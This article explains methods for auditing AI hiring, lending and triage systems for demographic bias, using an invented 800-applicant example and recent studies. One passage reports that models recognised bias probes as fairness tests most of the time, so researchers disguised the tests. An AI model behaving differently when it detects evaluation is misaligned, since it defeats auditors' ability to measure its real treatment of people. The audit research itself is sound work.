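In a hypothetical audit, an employer's classifier decides which of 800 applicants to interview, with 200 applicants in each combination of race and sex. The employer then adds a fairness instruction to the prompt and runs the classifier on the same applications again.

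| | Interviews before | Interviews after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 110 (55%) | 84 (42%) |
| White women | 102 (51%) | 116 (58%) |
| Black men | 98 (49%) | 116 (58%) |
| Black women | 90 (45%) | 84 (42%) |
| Gap between white and Black applicants | 6 points | 0 |
| Gap between men and women | 4 points | 0 |
| Largest gap between any two intersections | 10 points | 16 points |

Black women, who already had the lowest interview rate, now get fewer interviews, and so do white men. An audit of race and sex separately would still show complete success. The two groups share neither race nor sex, so their losses cancel out when the averages for each race or each sex are compared.

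With only 400 white and 400 Black applicants, the 95% interval for the original racial gap runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the employer could not be sure there was a gap to correct.

Real intersections are often much smaller than 200 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a small group's outcomes must be before a test can detect a disadvantage. For example, if a classifier rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in sixteen, or 6.25% of the time. That is above the usual 5% significance threshold, so no result for a group of four could show that the classifier disadvantages it.

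One way to reduce the influence of noisy estimates is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that this relaxes the standard most for the smallest groups. If the weighted gap is limited to 0.01, a group with 2% of applicants would pass with a 40-point gap (0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008), while a group with half of applicants would fail with a 3-point gap (0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015).

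*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara and Cozzi, 2025) instead keeps the same measure but uses a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. The interval for a small group may still be too wide to support a conclusion, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is. The auditor can also add paired tests, since writing more test applications is easier than finding more members of a rare group.

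### Changing the cue and the context

Bias can depend on the cue and on the rest of the prompt, so the auditor should vary the cues separately and together, inside the prompt the system will use.

Young and Matthews tested Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, each describing the same patient as a man and as a woman. When the two ratings differed, both models more often rated the woman's case as less urgent. In Gemini, this imbalance appeared only when the name and the stated gender changed together, so a test that changed only the stated gender would have missed it. In DeepSeek, changing the stated gender alone was enough to produce the imbalance.

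Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models always ranked them as tied, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

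The researchers then disguised the test by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing these across races. The models identified it unprompted as a fairness test only 2% of the time. No racial gap in hiring, lending or medical triage remained statistically significant after correction. The order of the list had an effect about as large as any demographic difference, so an auditor has to rotate the order.

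Rewording the instructions seemed at first to reverse the racial gap, by 0.32 rating points. But names from different racial groups had appeared on different applications, and when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the change was only 0.01 points. Auditors should check every subset of the data for this kind of mismatch. The overall result is encouraging, but it comes from short prompts in which names were the only demographic cue.

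### Comparing each case with its blinded decision

Suppose the employer in the invented audit also runs every application through the classifier with race and sex removed, and the classifier selects 100 people from each group for interviews. The employer can then count how many people gain or lose an interview when the applications include race and sex.

| | Before: gained | Before: lost | After: gained | After: lost |
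|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 12 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| White women | 5 | 3 | 22 | 6 |
| Black men | 3 | 5 | 22 | 6 |
| Black women | 2 | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| Total reversed | 44 | | 112 | |

The instruction reduced the gaps for race and sex to zero, but raised the share of applicants whose decisions were reversed from 5.5% to 14%. Even the group totals understate the number of reversals. Black women received 16 fewer interviews than under blinding, but 28 of them received a different decision.

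Something similar happens in real models. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models with written reasoning switched on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending and credit default from up to 5,000 records per task, each with the sex or race stated in two ways. Reasoning widened the demographic parity gap in four of the nine model-task combinations, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one.

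The number of pairs with different decisions rose in all nine. Across 41,404 pairs, reasoning removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508. For QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the parity gap on the income task shrank by 1.8 points, but the share of people whose prediction depended on their stated sex rose from 3.2% to 9.0%.

Some disagreement is random, so the auditor should also run identical prompts twice. In Young and Matthews's study, repeating a prompt changed 0.4% of ratings. Hiding name, age and gender cut Gemini 3 Flash's disagreement rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about as low as the test could measure. With those details visible, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super gave different ratings within 43.8% of pairs. The changes went in both directions almost equally often, so comparing averages would have missed most of them.

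A blinded decision can still be wrong or depend on proxies, so the auditor also needs to check its accuracy before using it as the standard.

### Probing the embeddings and repeating the audit

After concept erasure, the auditor should train new neural networks to predict the protected attribute from the erased embeddings. This should be done separately for qualified and unqualified people, because erasing the attribute across everyone can create new differences within each set. The test should only include people whose data was not used to fit the eraser. Each network's accuracy should be compared with the share of the largest group in its set, which is often well above 50%.

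If a probe can predict a demographic attribute from the embeddings, that information is available to the classifier, but the classifier may not use it. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found that bias inside a language model and bias in its film and book recommendations can move in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, editing the activations lowered a measure of internal gender bias for films from 0.007 to 0.001 but raised the bias in the recommendations from 0.400 to 0.499. Changing the prompt lowered the bias in the recommendations to 0.380 and left the internal measure at 0.007. Auditors therefore have to test both the embeddings and the decisions.

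The audit's result applies only to the version of the system tested. *DeFrame* (2026) cites evidence that measured bias can vary substantially when instructions are reformatted or examples are added. Changes meant to improve a system can also affect its fairness. When Young and Matthews asked five models to reason step by step, four gave different answers to the male and female versions more often, and all five agreed less with human triage decisions. An operator who keeps the original test cases, settings and raw answers can repeat the audit after each change and see which decisions are different.

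### Unequal explanations

Even when a model makes the same decision for people from different groups, it can explain that decision differently. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a fixed decision, such as rejecting a loan, and had them explain it for two people who differed only in a demographic cue. The 80 scenarios produced 400 pairs of explanations, which differed in length by an average of 30 words. This difference alone is not evidence of bias, because explanations for two people from the same group would probably also differ in length, and the study did not test this.

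The direction of the differences is more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though that comparison used only eight scenarios. Differences by race were small and not significant. Four of the 25 directional comparisons were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

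Veldanda also tried instructing the models to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in the explanations' length, tone or expressed certainty in the two models tested. A rejected applicant who receives fewer reasons has less to correct or appeal against, so an operator who sends explanations to applicants should audit the explanations separately.

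### Clinical answers that change with a demographic prefix

A medical model can be equally accurate for every group and still change individual answers when someone adds a demographic detail. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi gave six models 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. They added prefixes such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" and compared the answers with those given without a prefix. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

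The study also gives a rate for each model, from 16% for MedGemma 27B to 59% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, so each is probably the share of questions on which at least one of the six prefixes changed the answer.

Not all of these changes are demographic bias. The models ran at a setting that adds randomness, so some answers would have changed without a prefix, and the comparison does not subtract those changes. Some prefixes also contradicted the case, as when "a 45-year-old white male" preceded a description of a 25-year-old woman. No clinician checked whether the changed answers were worse. The 20.3% is therefore a reason to examine individual cases, but it does not estimate how often race or sex distorts medical advice.

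### Equal treatment where a difference matters

An intervention can also make a model ignore differences it should consider. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 16,000 questions. Half call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. One question is which item a shop with a no-headwear rule might refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

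Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two common bias tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on questions that require recognising relevant differences between demographic groups. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising these differences. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it when given such instructions.

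Later researchers commonly took such results to mean that models lack this ability. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that models may have it but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule. They had ten models decide whether group membership was relevant before answering the question. On questions requiring different treatment, this gave the best score of the five kinds of prompt tested in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

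Their results for GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action questions show both the strength and weakness of the argument. The last column is calculated from the published overall accuracy.

| Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77% | 44% |
| Second attempt, average of three prompts | 25% | 91% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% |
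| Two steps, with the correct first step supplied | 92% | 80% |

Two of the three second-attempt prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and the third only repeated the question. These prompts pushed the model towards equal treatment, while the two-step method pushed it towards treating groups differently. In the first step of that method, the model judged group membership relevant in 97% of the questions, although it was relevant in only half. The high score in the third row therefore does not show that the model can tell when group membership is relevant.

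The last row supports Zhang and colleagues more strongly. When they supplied the correct first step, the model could usually act on it, although this also revealed much of the answer. On two of the four tests, supplying the wrong first step barely changed most models' results. The evidence suggests that a model with a low score may still have the relevant knowledge, but the two-step method does not reliably help it judge when to use that knowledge.

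The affirmative action questions also depend on contested values, and an employer's legal duties may require an answer that the test counts as wrong. An auditor can avoid this problem by including cases where the right answer differs between groups for factual reasons. For example, after the intervention, the classifier should still identify a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL as anaemia in a man but not in a woman.
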